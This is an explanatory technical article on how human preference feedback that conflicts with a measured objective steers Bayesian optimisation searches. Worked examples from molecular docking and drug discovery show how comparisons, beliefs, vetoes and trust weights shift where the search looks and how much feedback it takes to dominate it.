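# Human feedback that conflicts with the objective of an optimisation

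## What does it mean for human feedback to conflict with the objective?

Some optimisation methods let a person guide an automated search for the option that scores highest on a measured quantity, for example by choosing the better of two candidates. This feedback conflicts with the objective when the person's judgements favour an option other than the highest-scoring one. The feedback then steers the search away from the options that score best.

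In a typical case from drug discovery, a program searches a library of molecules for the best docking score, a computed estimate of how tightly a molecule binds to a target protein. A chemist occasionally compares two candidates and picks the one they think is better. The chemist keeps picking molecules that a laboratory could make easily, even when the rejected molecule has a better docking score. *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues, 2024) mentions this preference as one that experts may bring to an automated laboratory, and notes that it can conflict with the objective.

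A chemist can have good reasons for giving feedback that conflicts with the objective. In *FSscore*, Neeser, Correia and Schwaller (2023) trained a generator of new molecules to maximise docking to the dopamine D2 receptor, a target of antipsychotic drugs. The generator drifted towards greasy molecules with many aromatic rings, and only 30% of its output passed common filters for drug-like molecules. When they instead rewarded it using a score for how easy a molecule is to make, which they had tuned on an expert's pairwise choices, 69% passed. However, these molecules had lower docking scores than those from a generator that followed a standard rule-based measure of synthetic difficulty.

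The *objective*, written f, is the measured quantity that the search is meant to maximise. Docking programs usually report a binding energy, for which more negative is better, so f here is that energy with its sign reversed. *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) uses the same convention for a search over about 249,455 molecules. A *human signal* is any judgement by a person that redirects the search: a comparison, a veto, or a stated belief about where the good options lie.

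### How the search works

Docking is an example of a black-box objective. The search can get a molecule's score, but it has no formula for f and no explanation of why the molecule scored as it did. Evaluations are often slow and expensive. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical materials problem with 5 to 15 design variables, in which each experiment takes days to weeks and costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. Nobody can try every design at that price, so it is important to choose the next experiment well.

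Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for making that choice. The search starts with a handful of evaluated options and fits a *surrogate model* to their scores. The surrogate model is most often a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar options tend to have similar scores. For each untried option, it gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. An *acquisition function* combines these into a single number per option. The search evaluates the option with the highest number, adds the result to its data, fits the surrogate model again, and repeats.

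In one turn of the loop, the surrogate model might predict a docking score of 0.60 for molecule P, with a standard deviation of only 0.05 because the search has already evaluated several close relatives of P. For molecule Q, which resembles nothing in the data, it predicts 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.30. A common acquisition function, the upper confidence bound, adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the prediction. With a multiple of two, P gets 0.70 and Q gets 1.10, so the search docks Q. If Q scores 0.30, the refitted model has little uncertainty about Q and lowers its predictions for molecules like Q, so P ranks above them on the next turn.

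Evaluating Q was *exploration*, because the model was uncertain there and the molecule might have been good. Evaluating P is *exploitation*, because the model already predicts a good value. *Exploration strategies for Gaussian process bandit optimization with inference regret guarantees* (2026) treats the design of an acquisition function as a trade-off between the two. A search that only exploits can settle on the first decent region it finds, while one that only explores uses evaluations on regions that the data already show to be poor. The trade-off also explains why human guidance can have so much influence. Early in a search, the surrogate model is uncertain nearly everywhere, so a person's hint can easily determine which of many open regions the search visits.

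*Thompson sampling* uses randomness to strike the balance. The surrogate model describes a range of functions that fit the data, some more probable than others. Thompson sampling draws one at random, in proportion to its probability, and evaluates the option where that function is highest. In the example above, the drawn value for P is almost always close to 0.60, while the value for Q can be anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1. If the two draws are independent, Q's value is higher about 37% of the time. Thompson sampling therefore evaluates uncertain options some of the time without an explicit bonus, and does so less often as the data accumulate. Kristiadi and colleagues build their method for using expert feedback on this rule.

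### Two regions and the measure of regret

A problem with two regions can show most of what can go wrong. Options in region A score 1.0 on the objective and options in region B score 0.6, but the person prefers B. In the docking case, A holds molecules that bind tightly but need a long and difficult synthesis, and B holds molecules that bind less well but take only two or three steps to make. *HapBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) uses a problem with the same structure, with one option worth 1 and another worth a smaller number c, in a proof about the loss caused by misplaced trust.

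*Regret* measures how far a search falls short of the best possible score. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the two usual versions. Here, f* is the highest value of the objective, and x₁, x₂, and so on are the options the search evaluates.

- Simple regret after T evaluations is f* minus the best score found so far.
- Cumulative regret after T evaluations is the sum of f* − f(x_t) over all of them.

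A search that visits B, B, A and B gets evaluations worth 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6. Its simple regret is 0.4 after each of the first two evaluations and zero from the third onward. Its cumulative regret after all four is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.2, and each further visit to B would add 0.4.

The choice between the two measures depends on whether bad evaluations matter in themselves. A drug company that wants one good molecule cares about simple regret. If every evaluation is a treatment given to a patient, each bad one counts, and cumulative regret is the better measure. The best score found is at least as good as the average, so simple regret can never exceed cumulative regret divided by T. The choice of measure makes a difference when a human signal favours B. A search that goes to B nine times out of ten but finds A once has no simple regret, though its cumulative regret keeps growing.

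Both measures require f*, which is seldom known during a search. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, point out that they can compute regret only after scoring the entire library. A laboratory that follows a chemist towards B may therefore be unable to tell that it is 0.4 short.

### How comparisons become a number

People find it hard to give a molecule a score out of ten and stick to the scale, so many systems ask them for comparisons. A *preference model*, written r, turns the comparisons into a score for every option. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers B to A depends only on the difference between the two scores:

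P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(B) − r(A))))

If r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chemist picks B with probability 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The probability is one half when the difference is zero and about 0.95 when it is 3. In practice, the search infers r from the chemist's choices. If the chemist picked B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1.

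In this model, the difference in r reflects how consistently a person chooses B, and it has no fixed relation to the units of f. A chemist who finds B only slightly better but always chooses it produces a very large difference in r, while one who strongly prefers B but chooses carelessly may produce a small one. Whoever combines r and f therefore has to decide how much a gap of 1 in r should count against a gap of 0.4 in docking score.

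Much of the theory does not allow for such a decision because it uses a single function. In *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025), for instance, a hidden utility function generates the person's choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the search aims to find the maximum of that same function. The choices can be noisy, but they cannot point to the wrong goal, because the goal is defined as what the person prefers. Conflict requires two functions, one that the search measures and another that the person's judgements express.

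### Conflict, disagreement and noise

Let x* be the option with the highest value of the objective f. The human signal r conflicts with the objective if it ranks some option with a lower f above x*. In the two-region example, f(A) is greater than f(B) but r(B) is greater than r(A), so the signal conflicts. The definition also covers a veto, which ranks the forbidden option below every permitted one.

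The definition depends only on the top of the ranking, so conflict is much narrower than disagreement. Suppose a chemist ranking 100 molecules correctly names the best docker but puts the other 99 in exactly the reverse order. The chemist is wrong about 4,851 of the 4,950 pairs, but there is no conflict, because f and r peak at the same molecule, as does any sum of the two with positive weights. A second chemist, who ranks every molecule correctly except for swapping the top two, is wrong about only one pair. This is a conflict, although a mild one if the top two molecules dock almost equally well.

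Giroux and colleagues prove a version of this for Bayesian optimisation. In their method, an expert's stated belief about where good options lie scales the acquisition function up or down. The only part of the belief that affects their regret guarantee is the value it assigns to the true optimum. If that value is the highest possible, the guarantee is the same as for a search without human input, however wrong the belief is about other options. They add that this result concerns the guarantee, not any particular run. This matters for short searches, because a chemist who is right about the best molecule but also rates many poor ones highly can still use up all twenty available experiments before the search reaches the best one.

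Guidance that is generally sensible can also conflict with the objective. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) includes a task where the goal is to find the neural network design with the highest accuracy on one set of images (ImageNet16-120), and the guidance is each design's accuracy on another (CIFAR-10). The two problems are closely related, but the best design for one set of images is not the best for the other. The guidance here is a proxy measurement, but a person's feedback can conflict with the objective in the same way.

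Noise is also different from conflict. Suppose the chemist prefers A, which is also better under the objective, but picks the wrong molecule 30% of the time through haste or inattention. A majority vote favours the wrong region about 16% of the time over 5 comparisons and about 2% over 25. If the chemist instead prefers B and makes mistakes equally often, the majority favours B about 84% of the time after 5 comparisons and 98% after 25. Collecting more labels therefore helps when the chemist is careless, but when the chemist prefers B, it only makes the preference model more certain of a ranking that conflicts with f.

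Real judgements contain both. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, collected more than 5,000 pairwise choices from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. Two preliminary rounds included some pairs twice. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the chemists agreed with their own earlier choices at about 0.6, and with one another at only 0.40 and 0.32. The choices were noisy, but when the researchers trained a model on them, it got steadily better at predicting new ones. Its score on a standard measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from about 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to above 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when the data ran out.

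So the chemists' choices were noisy, but they reflected a preference stable enough to learn. The learned score had a correlation below 0.4 with every standard property the researchers tried, so existing software was not already computing this preference. The score leaned slightly towards molecules that are simpler to make, although Choung and colleagues warn against reading much into correlations of that size. They compared the score only with properties of the molecule itself, not with docking to a particular protein, so their results do not show how often these chemists would overrule a docking program. The results do make it unlikely that the chemists' choices were only random error around a shared standard.

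Pooling feedback from several people can hide a conflict. In *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, seven chemists based their selections largely on the arrangement of rings in a molecule, and two of them had clearly contrasting preferences for rings. If one chemist always picks region A and another always picks region B, a preference model fitted to both sets of answers will rate the regions equally, as if the chemists had chosen at random.

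Changes over time can have the same effect as pooling. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, observe that people may change their objective mid-search, while the usual methods assume that one fixed function explains all their choices. Researchers also often treat a reversed choice as noise without examining what the person meant by it. Suppose a chemist favours A over B for twenty comparisons, learns how hard A is to synthesise, and favours B for the next twenty. Together, the choices average out to indifference. The later choices conflict with the objective even though they reflect what the chemist now wants.

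### Four sources of conflict

Suppose the chemist prefers B to A in every comparison. The reason could be a mistaken belief about the objective, a further goal, an unstated constraint, or deliberate misdirection, but the preference model receives the same labels in each case.

A chemist with a mistaken belief shares the search's goal of finding the highest docking score, but wrongly thinks that the molecules in B have it. Blumer and colleagues model two ways such errors arise. The guide may have access to only some of the features that determine the outcome, as when a model of a chemical reaction leaves out a competing side reaction. Or the guide may see all of these features but weigh them wrongly, overrating one or neglecting another, or may consider a factor that has no effect. One of their test tasks is a chemical reactor in which the objective is the yield of an intermediate product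 and the guidance is the share of the starting material that has reacted. A higher share is a good sign at first, but the intermediate reacts further, so continuing the reaction eventually destroys it. The researchers therefore class this guidance as misleading late.

A further goal is something that the person values and the objective leaves out. The chemist in the opening case knows that A docks better but also cares about synthesis. Dang and colleagues list synthetic accessibility, stability and toxicity among the considerations that chemists weigh and that a search on binding affinity alone overlooks. They also describe how these properties trade off against each other. For example, adding a bulky chemical group can strengthen binding but lower solubility or make the molecule more toxic. In such cases, the signal accurately reflects what the person wants, and the objective is incomplete.

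An unstated constraint is a limit that nobody wrote into the search. Unlike a further goal, it cannot be outweighed by a high score. A chemist who merely likes easy syntheses might accept A if it scored 3.0 instead of 1.0, but if A contains a group that the laboratory has no permission to handle, the score is irrelevant. Yu and colleagues give an example from antibody design, where many sequences that look optimal on paper have an impossible electric charge or repeats that nobody can manufacture. Their system, AntBO, avoids such sequences by confining its search to ones similar to known, workable antibodies. Without that restriction, the limit would have entered the search only through a biologist's vetoes, and each veto of a high-scoring sequence would have looked like a conflict.

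Deliberate misdirection is feedback from someone who wants the search to end up in the wrong place, such as a supplier who sells the ingredients for B. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulates a related case, in which agents using Thompson sampling learned from the recorded results of an expert who was right only some of the time. The "mistaken" expert chose at random among the inferior actions when it was wrong, and at worst the agents gained nothing from its data. The "adversarial" expert's wrong choices were the actions that would be best in a different world, so they all supported one false picture. When this expert was seldom right, the agents ended with more regret than agents that had no expert.

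The paper's "mistaken" expert corresponds to noise in the sense used here, since the expert's errors have no common direction. The paper's adversary need not be hostile, because a sincere chemist with a coherent but wrong theory of what makes molecules bind could supply the same data and do the agents the same harm.

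## How does a conflicting signal change where the search looks?

A chemist's preference for region B affects the search only if it changes which molecule the program docks next. The program can build the preference into that choice in five main ways. It can add the preference to the objective, multiply the acquisition function by a belief about where the best option lies, shift the surrogate model's predictions, remove molecules from the search, or let the chemist choose some of the evaluations directly. Docking results can eventually correct bad advice in only some of these cases. Many published methods include safeguards, such as a weight that decays over time, but it is easier to see how the errors arise without them.

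### Adding a preference to the objective

Kristiadi and colleagues add the expert's learned preference to the predicted score. At each turn, their search evaluates the option x with the highest value of

f̂(x) + γ r̂(x)

Here, f̂ is a random draw from the surrogate model, as in ordinary Thompson sampling, and r̂ is a random draw from the preference model. The *trust weight* γ sets how strongly the preference counts. The paper keeps it at 1 for simplicity.

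Suppose r(A) is 0 and r(B) is 1, as for the chemist who picked B in 73 of 100 comparisons. If the draws are close to the true values, A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6 + γ. With γ = 1, B scores 1.6 and the search goes there. The search goes to B whenever γ(r(B) − r(A)) exceeds 0.4, which is A's lead on the objective. A chemist who picks B 95% of the time has a gap in r of about 3, so even a γ of 0.14 is enough. The number of comparisons also matters, because the preference model has to learn this gap from them.

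Docking more molecules cannot correct the error. Even if the surrogate model predicts f exactly, with 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, the sum is still higher for B. Extra data can even shift the search further towards B. Suppose that γ = 1, the gap in r is exactly 1, and the model's predictions for both regions are correct, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The random draws then send about 8% of evaluations to A. Once repeated evaluations have removed the uncertainty about B, that share falls to about 2%. Once the uncertainty about A is gone too, the search stops visiting A. If γ(r(B) − r(A)) is below 0.4, extra data instead make the search settle on A.

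The pull can also be gradual. Suppose the options are settings x of a single dial, with f = −x² and r = −(x − 4)². The objective is highest at 0 and the person's preference is highest at 4. The sum −x² − γ(x − 4)² peaks where its slope, −2x − 2γ(x − 4), equals zero, so the search settles at

x = 4γ / (1 + γ)

| Trust weight γ | Setting x | Loss on the objective (x²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
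| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 13.2 |

In the dial example, any positive trust weight γ moves the search away from the best setting, but for small γ the loss is only about 16γ², so halving γ cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. In the two-region example, the loss is zero up to the threshold and then jumps to 0.4, because there are no molecules between A and B, whereas the dial has compromise settings between 0 and 4. Lowering γ a little always reduces the loss with the dial, but in the two-region example it makes no difference unless it takes the search back across the threshold.

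### Multiplying the acquisition function by a belief

Some experts can say roughly where the best option lies without comparing any pairs. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, represent this belief as a probability distribution π(x), which is high where the person expects to find the best option. In its simplest form, the search evaluates the option with the highest value of

α(x) π(x)

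where α is the acquisition function. They prove their results for *expected improvement*, a common choice of α. It is the average amount by which an option would beat the best score so far, counting zero whenever it falls short.

Suppose the search has evaluated several molecules in B, and the best of them scored 0.6. For an untried molecule in A, the surrogate model predicts 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. For an untried molecule in B, it predicts 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected improvement is 0.076 for the molecule in A and 0.020 for the one in B, so a search without advice would try A next. If the chemist's belief gives 0.1 to A and 0.9 to B, multiplying each expected improvement by that belief gives 0.0076 for A and 0.018 for B, so the search stays in B.

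In this case, the objective data can correct the error. Each evaluation in B reduces the uncertainty there, which lowers the expected improvement of the remaining B molecules. Once their standard deviation falls below about 0.02, A has the larger product and the search tries it. The delay depends on how confident the chemist was. If the belief gave only 0.001 to A, the standard deviation in B would have to fall below 0.0002, and if it gave zero, the search would never visit A. Hvarfner and colleagues therefore require π to be positive everywhere. They warn that a poorly chosen belief would still permanently slow this form of the search, so their full method gradually reduces the belief's influence.

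The correction also depends on the acquisition function. Expected improvement falls towards zero in a region that the search has fully explored, but an upper confidence bound falls only to the region's actual score. With an upper confidence bound, even when the search has measured both regions exactly, the products are 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 for A and 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 for B, so no amount of data brings the search back to A. Giroux and colleagues prove regret bounds that show a similar contrast when the multiplier cannot fall to zero. With expected improvement and noise-free measurements, a wrong belief raises their bound on simple regret by at most a constant factor. With an upper confidence bound and noisy measurements, it adds a term to the bound that can grow in proportion to the number of evaluations.

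*Bayesian Optimization with a Prior for the Optimum* (2020) combines the same kind of belief with a model of the data. A misleading belief pushed its search away from the optimum early on, but the search later recovered. *Incorporating Expert Prior in Bayesian Optimisation via Space Warping* (2020) instead uses the belief to stretch the parts of the search space that the person favours and shrink the rest. If the chemist favours B, the molecules in A end up closer together in the warped space. The surrogate model then treats them as more alike than they are, so one poor result in A lowers its predictions for the others too much.

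In one test of warping, on a three-dimensional function, the search beat the standard method when the belief was off by 5% or 10% of the search space, and did about as well at 20%. That belief was broad enough to cover the whole space, so the test was of a vague hint that was slightly wrong. A confident belief in the wrong region could do more damage, and Hvarfner and colleagues point out that experiments have not shown the warping method recovering from a misleading belief.

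### Shifting the surrogate model's predictions

A Gaussian process starts from a *prior mean*, written m(x), which is the score it predicts for each option before it has any data. Researchers usually set it to zero or another constant. Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, note that a simplified model of the system can take its place, which is a way to bring in an expert's knowledge. After one noise-free evaluation with result y₁ at the point x₁, the prediction for another point x becomes

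μ(x) = m(x) + ρ (y₁ − m(x₁))

where ρ is the correlation that the model assumes between the two points, if it starts out equally uncertain about both. The evaluation corrects the prediction at x by a fraction ρ of the error that it revealed at x₁.

Suppose the chemist wrongly believes that the molecules in A bind very poorly and scores them all at −1, when the true value is +1. The search docks one of them and gets 1.0, which is 2 higher than predicted. For another molecule in A whose correlation with the first is 0.5, the prediction rises only to −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, which is still below the 0.6 that the search gets in B. If all the molecules in A have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the prediction for an untried one reaches 0.33 after two evaluations and 0.6 after four, and exceeds B's 0.6 only after the fifth.

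Objective data can therefore correct the error, but only if the search evaluates molecules in or near A, which it may not do. If the standard deviation for untried molecules is 0.3, an upper confidence bound with a multiple of two gives A a score of −1 + 0.6 = −0.4, and the search stays in B. The standard deviation would have to be above 0.8 for the search to move to A. In a Gaussian process with fixed settings, a surprising result does not raise the standard deviation, which depends on where the evaluations were made and not on their results. An error of 2 therefore leaves the same uncertainty about the chemist's other predictions as an error of zero would.

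The prior mean affects the search even when it contains no advice. *What do you Mean?* (2020) compares eight ways of setting it and finds that the choice can strongly affect how fast the search converges. On synthetic problems with five or more dimensions, setting it to the worst score observed so far consistently worked best, apparently because low predictions for untried options made the search exploit more. A chemist who puts A at −1 also lowers the model's predictions, but only in the region with the best molecules.

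The shift can also happen throughout the search. In *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a language model, rather than a person, suggests a promising region at every step. The method then raises the surrogate's predictions in and around that region and leaves its uncertainty unchanged. The increase depends on the remaining uncertainty, so the advice has less effect as the search evaluates the region. If the language model names B with a confidence of 0.8, the average prediction for B rises by 0.8 standard deviations. That is an increase of 0.24 when the standard deviation is 0.3, but only 0.04 once evaluations have reduced it to 0.05.

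The paper also proves that, even with misleading advice, the regret bound stays within a constant factor of the standard one. The proof covers a simplified version of the method in which the preferred region and the strength of the shift are fixed. With only twenty evaluations, a constant factor can still determine whether the search finds A.

### Vetoes and smaller search spaces

A veto removes options from the search completely. The program evaluates the option with the highest α(x) in a permitted set S. If the chemist vetoes region A, S contains only B. The search can then do no better than 0.6, and its simple regret stays at 0.4 however long it runs.

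No data on the objective can correct this error, because the program never compares A's acquisition score with B's. Even if the surrogate model predicted a high score for A from similar molecules in S, the search would not change. A veto is equivalent to a belief π that gives A exactly zero, or to an added preference with an infinite penalty.

People often impose this kind of limit without thinking of it as advice. Most Bayesian optimisation software requires the user to set a range for each variable before the search starts, and a range that is too narrow excludes the best option just as a veto does. Ha, Rana and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Search Space* that on a completely new problem, the chosen region may not contain the optimum. Standard results guarantee that the search converges to the optimum only if the region contains it. Since they can't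 guarantee convergence otherwise without knowing more about the objective, they aim for a score close to the optimum and enlarge the region as the search proceeds.

Some tools let the user combine vetoes with milder forms of steering. *GEMS* (Robinson, Weissbach and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for designing safer chemicals with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best molecules in a population. Chemists can choose the starting population, delete molecules from it, penalise chemical groups and change the weights in the scoring function. Deleting a molecule is weaker than a veto, because the algorithm may produce it again from those that remain.

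A penalty works like an added preference, so a high enough score can outweigh it. In a scenario illustrating the tool, a chemist looking for new antioxidants notices that halogenated phenols keep scoring well because their high antioxidant activity outweighs the penalty for poor biodegradability. The chemist therefore raises the weight on biodegradability. For another group of compounds, the chemist sets a visual alert instead of a penalty and judges each case individually.

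Robinson and colleagues also compared the top 100 molecules from an unsteered run and an expert-guided run. The unsteered molecules had higher scores, but planning software found a way to synthesise only 32 of them, compared with 65 of the guided molecules. The researchers call this preliminary evidence, and the comparison does not separate the effect of deleting molecules from that of the other controls.

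### Starting points and picks from a list

A person can also choose evaluations directly, most simply by choosing the starting points and then letting the search continue as usual. Suppose the chemist picks five molecules from B, and they all score about 0.6. If the surrogate model predicts the average of the scores so far for anything unfamiliar, it also predicts 0.6 for A, but with a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 0.05 for B. With a multiple of two, the upper confidence bounds are 1.2 for A and 0.7 for B, so the bad advice wastes five evaluations before the search moves to A on the sixth.

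This relies on a realistic estimate of the uncertainty about A. Many programs estimate from the data how much the objective varies. Five molecules with nearly identical scores suggest that it hardly varies, and if the standard deviation for A comes out at 0.03, the search is unlikely to leave B. Starting points chosen by people often resemble one another. In a study by Savage and del Rio Chanona, postgraduate chemical engineers could choose up to eight starting points for a simulated process that grows cyanobacteria to produce a pigment. Most of their choices followed rules of thumb, such as keeping the light or the nitrogen feed constant, or steadily increasing or decreasing it. The rules worked well on that problem, but they would have been less useful if the best schedule had been irregular.

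The same study let participants influence every later evaluation as well. At each turn, the program finds the option x* with the highest acquisition score and adds several alternatives that also score well but differ from it and from one another. It shows the person the predicted result and uncertainty for each, and evaluates the one they pick:

next point = the person's choice from {x*, x₁, …, xₚ₋₁}

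where p is the number of options on the list. If the list contains molecules from both regions and the chemist always picks B, the search never evaluates A. The outcome is the same as under a veto, but it lasts only as long as the chemist keeps making that choice. The program also limits the chemist's influence, since a list with no B molecules on it leaves no way to choose B.

Savage and del Rio Chanona describe their approach as broadly optimistic, because the choices add no human bias to the surrogate model. Its predictions for A stay as accurate as the data allow, and the chemist sees them at every iteration. The data can therefore correct the error if they change the chemist's mind. The simulations also included an "adversarial" chooser who always picked the worst option on the list, and who did slightly worse when the list was longer because it contained more bad options.

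### Why the error sustains itself

Bad advice can also keep the search from collecting evidence that the advice is wrong. The search gathers data where the person points, so the surrogate model's uncertainty shrinks at B but remains high at A. Without advice, that uncertainty would eventually lead the search to A. Ha and colleagues prove that, at points far from all the data, an upper confidence bound stays close to its starting level no matter how many evaluations the search makes elsewhere. If the model predicts 0.5 for A with a standard deviation of 0.3, A's score stays at about 1.1 while B's falls towards 0.6.

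An added preference can cancel this attraction. Suppose γ(r(B) − r(A)) is 0.45, so that B's total falls towards 1.05. That is below A's score of 1.1, so the search tries A and measures 1.0. As the uncertainty about A disappears, A's score falls to 1.0, and the search goes back to B. If the preference is worth 0.6 instead, B's total never falls below 1.2, and the search never docks a molecule from A. The surrogate model continues to predict 0.5 for A, which is less than the search measures in B. Its predictions therefore match the chemist's advice, although it has no data from A. With these numbers, Thompson sampling would still send about one evaluation in a hundred to A, because it chooses using random draws.

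Multiplying by a belief or using a pessimistic prior mean can cause the same shortage of data, and a veto makes the shortage permanent. Bad starting points usually do not cause it, because nothing continues to favour B after the first few evaluations.

*Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem for agents that weigh the information they expect from an action against an estimate of how far its result will fall short of the goal. If the weight on information is too low, an agent can keep choosing actions that look good but reveal nothing new. The paper's bound on cumulative regret includes the largest possible error in the agent's estimate of the shortfall, summed over all steps. If this error stays at 0.4, it adds 0.4 to the bound at every step, or 20 after 50 steps. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the regret and does not cover human advice.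 In the two-region example, regret does grow this way, since 50 evaluations in B give a cumulative regret of exactly 20.

The preference model can also run short of data. Kristiadi and colleagues ask the expert only about pairs of options that the search has already evaluated. Once the search stays in B, almost every new question compares two molecules from B, so a chemist who dislikes A in general but would make an exception for one molecule may never get to say so. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that future versions could let experts consider the measured results, so that someone with a mistaken belief could change their answers, but this would help only after the search had measured something in A.

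Participants in the study by Savage and del Rio Chanona ran into a similar problem. When they passed over an option, the program did not evaluate it, so the model got no data on it and kept proposing it. One participant expected an option to do badly but picked it anyway, to "stop it getting recommended". This uses one evaluation but ends the repeated proposals, and if the participant is wrong about the option, the result will show it.

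### Wasted evaluations and wrong answers

The search can still produce a good final answer after misplaced evaluations. *πBO* returns the option with the best measured score, so the person's belief affects what the search evaluates but not how the program ranks the results. If the search has docked one molecule from A, the program reports that molecule, and the chemist's advice has only wasted the docking runs on B.

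If the program instead picks its final answer with the combined score f + γr, it can report the wrong molecule even though it has measured the right one. If the preference adds 0.45 to B's score, B gets 1.05 and A gets 1.0, so the program reports B, which is 0.4 worse than A on the objective. The same can happen with the dial. Suppose a search with γ = 1 tests the setting 0.5 and later settles at 2. Choosing by the objective gives 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, while choosing by the combined score gives 2, with a loss of 4.

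Choosing the final answer by f is therefore an easy way to protect anyone who wants the best option on the objective, but it works only if the search has evaluated a good option. With a preference worth 0.6 and an upper confidence bound, the search never measures anything in A, so the best measured molecule comes from B. A small budget can also end the search before it reaches a good option, even when more data would eventually have corrected the advice. Giroux and colleagues found that with their bounded multiplier, misleading beliefs tended to waste only a small part of the budget. They add that when the budget is small, such beliefs can still make the search do worse than one with no advice.

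## How much conflicting feedback does it take to dominate the search?

A human signal *dominates* a search when the search mostly follows the signal wherever the signal and the objective disagree. In the two-region example with an added preference and a trust weight of 1, this happens once the preference model puts B more than 0.4 ahead. If the chemist always picks B, one comparison is enough. The number of comparisons needed rises steeply as the gap on the objective grows.

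### Counting the comparisons

Let d = r(B) − r(A) be the strength of the person's preference for B. Suppose the preference model starts with a normal distribution for d with mean 0 and variance 1. It then favours neither region and gives a probability of about 5% to differences larger than 2 in either direction.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)). If the person picks B in all of n comparisons, the logarithm of the updated distribution is, apart from a constant,

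−d²/2 − n ln(1 + exp(−d))

The first term comes from the starting distribution and pulls the estimate towards zero. The second comes from the comparisons and pushes it up. The most probable value of d is where the slope, −d + n/(1 + exp(d)), equals zero, which gives

n = d(1 + exp(d))

With a trust weight of 1, B overtakes A when this estimate of d exceeds A's lead on the objective. Setting d equal to that lead and rounding the result up gives the number of comparisons needed.

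| A's lead on the objective | Comparisons needed | Predicted chance of choosing B at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 4 | 73% |
| 2 | 17 | 88% |
| 3 | 64 | 95% |

The last column shows why the number of comparisons needed rises so steeply. When the model already predicts that the chemist will pick B 95% of the time, another choice of B adds little information. Each comparison pushes the estimate up with a force of 1/(1 + exp(d)), which is 0.40 when d is 0.4 but only 0.05 when d is 3. The number needed therefore grows roughly exponentially with the gap, so the estimate grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It reaches about 3.4 after 100 choices of B in a row and 5.2 after 1,000.

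This calculation assumes that experts never contradict themselves, as do the simulations by Kristiadi and colleagues. At the lower feedback rate they tested, each turn of the search had a 10% chance of bringing three new comparisons, an average of 0.3 per evaluation. If every comparison were between A and B, the first batch would overturn a lead of 0.4. A lead of 2 would last about 57 evaluations and a lead of 3 about 213. Many laboratory searches end before 213 evaluations, so an occasional adviser can dominate the choice between two similar options without affecting the choice between two very different ones.

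### The effect of random draws

A search that uses Thompson sampling doesn't switch from A to B all at once. It draws a value of d at random for each evaluation and goes to B whenever that value exceeds A's lead. Suppose the search knows the objective exactly in both regions, and approximate the distribution of d by a normal curve centred on the best estimate. If q is the predicted chance of choosing B, the standard deviation of the curve is

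1 / √(1 + n q(1 − q))

For the lead of 0.4, this gives the following shares.

| Comparisons, all won by B | Estimate of d | Standard deviation | Evaluations that go to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.75 | 80% |
| 17 | 2.01 | 0.60 | 99.6% |

In the first row, the search has received no feedback from the chemist. Its preference model is untrained, but random draws from it still send about a third of the evaluations to the worse region. Each evaluation adds 0.14 regret on average, and this continues until feedback arrives, because docking more molecules doesn't train the preference model. Sparse feedback can therefore harm the search through random draws before any feedback arrives, as well as through the chemist's conflicting preferences afterwards.

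The noise matters less when the options are further apart. An untrained preference model sends about 16% of evaluations to B if A leads by 1, 2% if it leads by 2, and 0.1% if it leads by 3. A program could avoid the problem by leaving out the preference term until it has some comparisons, or by using the best estimate of d instead of a random draw. But with the best estimate, the search would go to B every time after one comparison, rather than half the time.

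### People who do not always choose B

Real people sometimes pick the option they usually reject. If the chemist picks B with probability p, the typical estimate after n comparisons satisfies

n = d / (p − 1/(1 + exp(−d)))

As n grows, the estimate approaches ln(p/(1 − p)), because at that value the model predicts B as often as the chemist chooses it. For p = 0.75, the limit is 1.10, so no amount of feedback from this chemist can overturn a lead of 2 at a trust weight of 1. The table gives the typical number of comparisons for two levels of consistency.

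| A's lead on the objective | Picks B 90% of the time | Picks B 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 53 |
| 2 | 105 | never |
| 3 | never | never |

A chemist who favours B inconsistently can still overturn a small lead. The chemist will eventually overturn a lead of 0.4 by picking B more than 60% of the time. For leads of 1, 2 and 3, the chemist must pick B more than 73%, 88% and 95% of the time, respectively.

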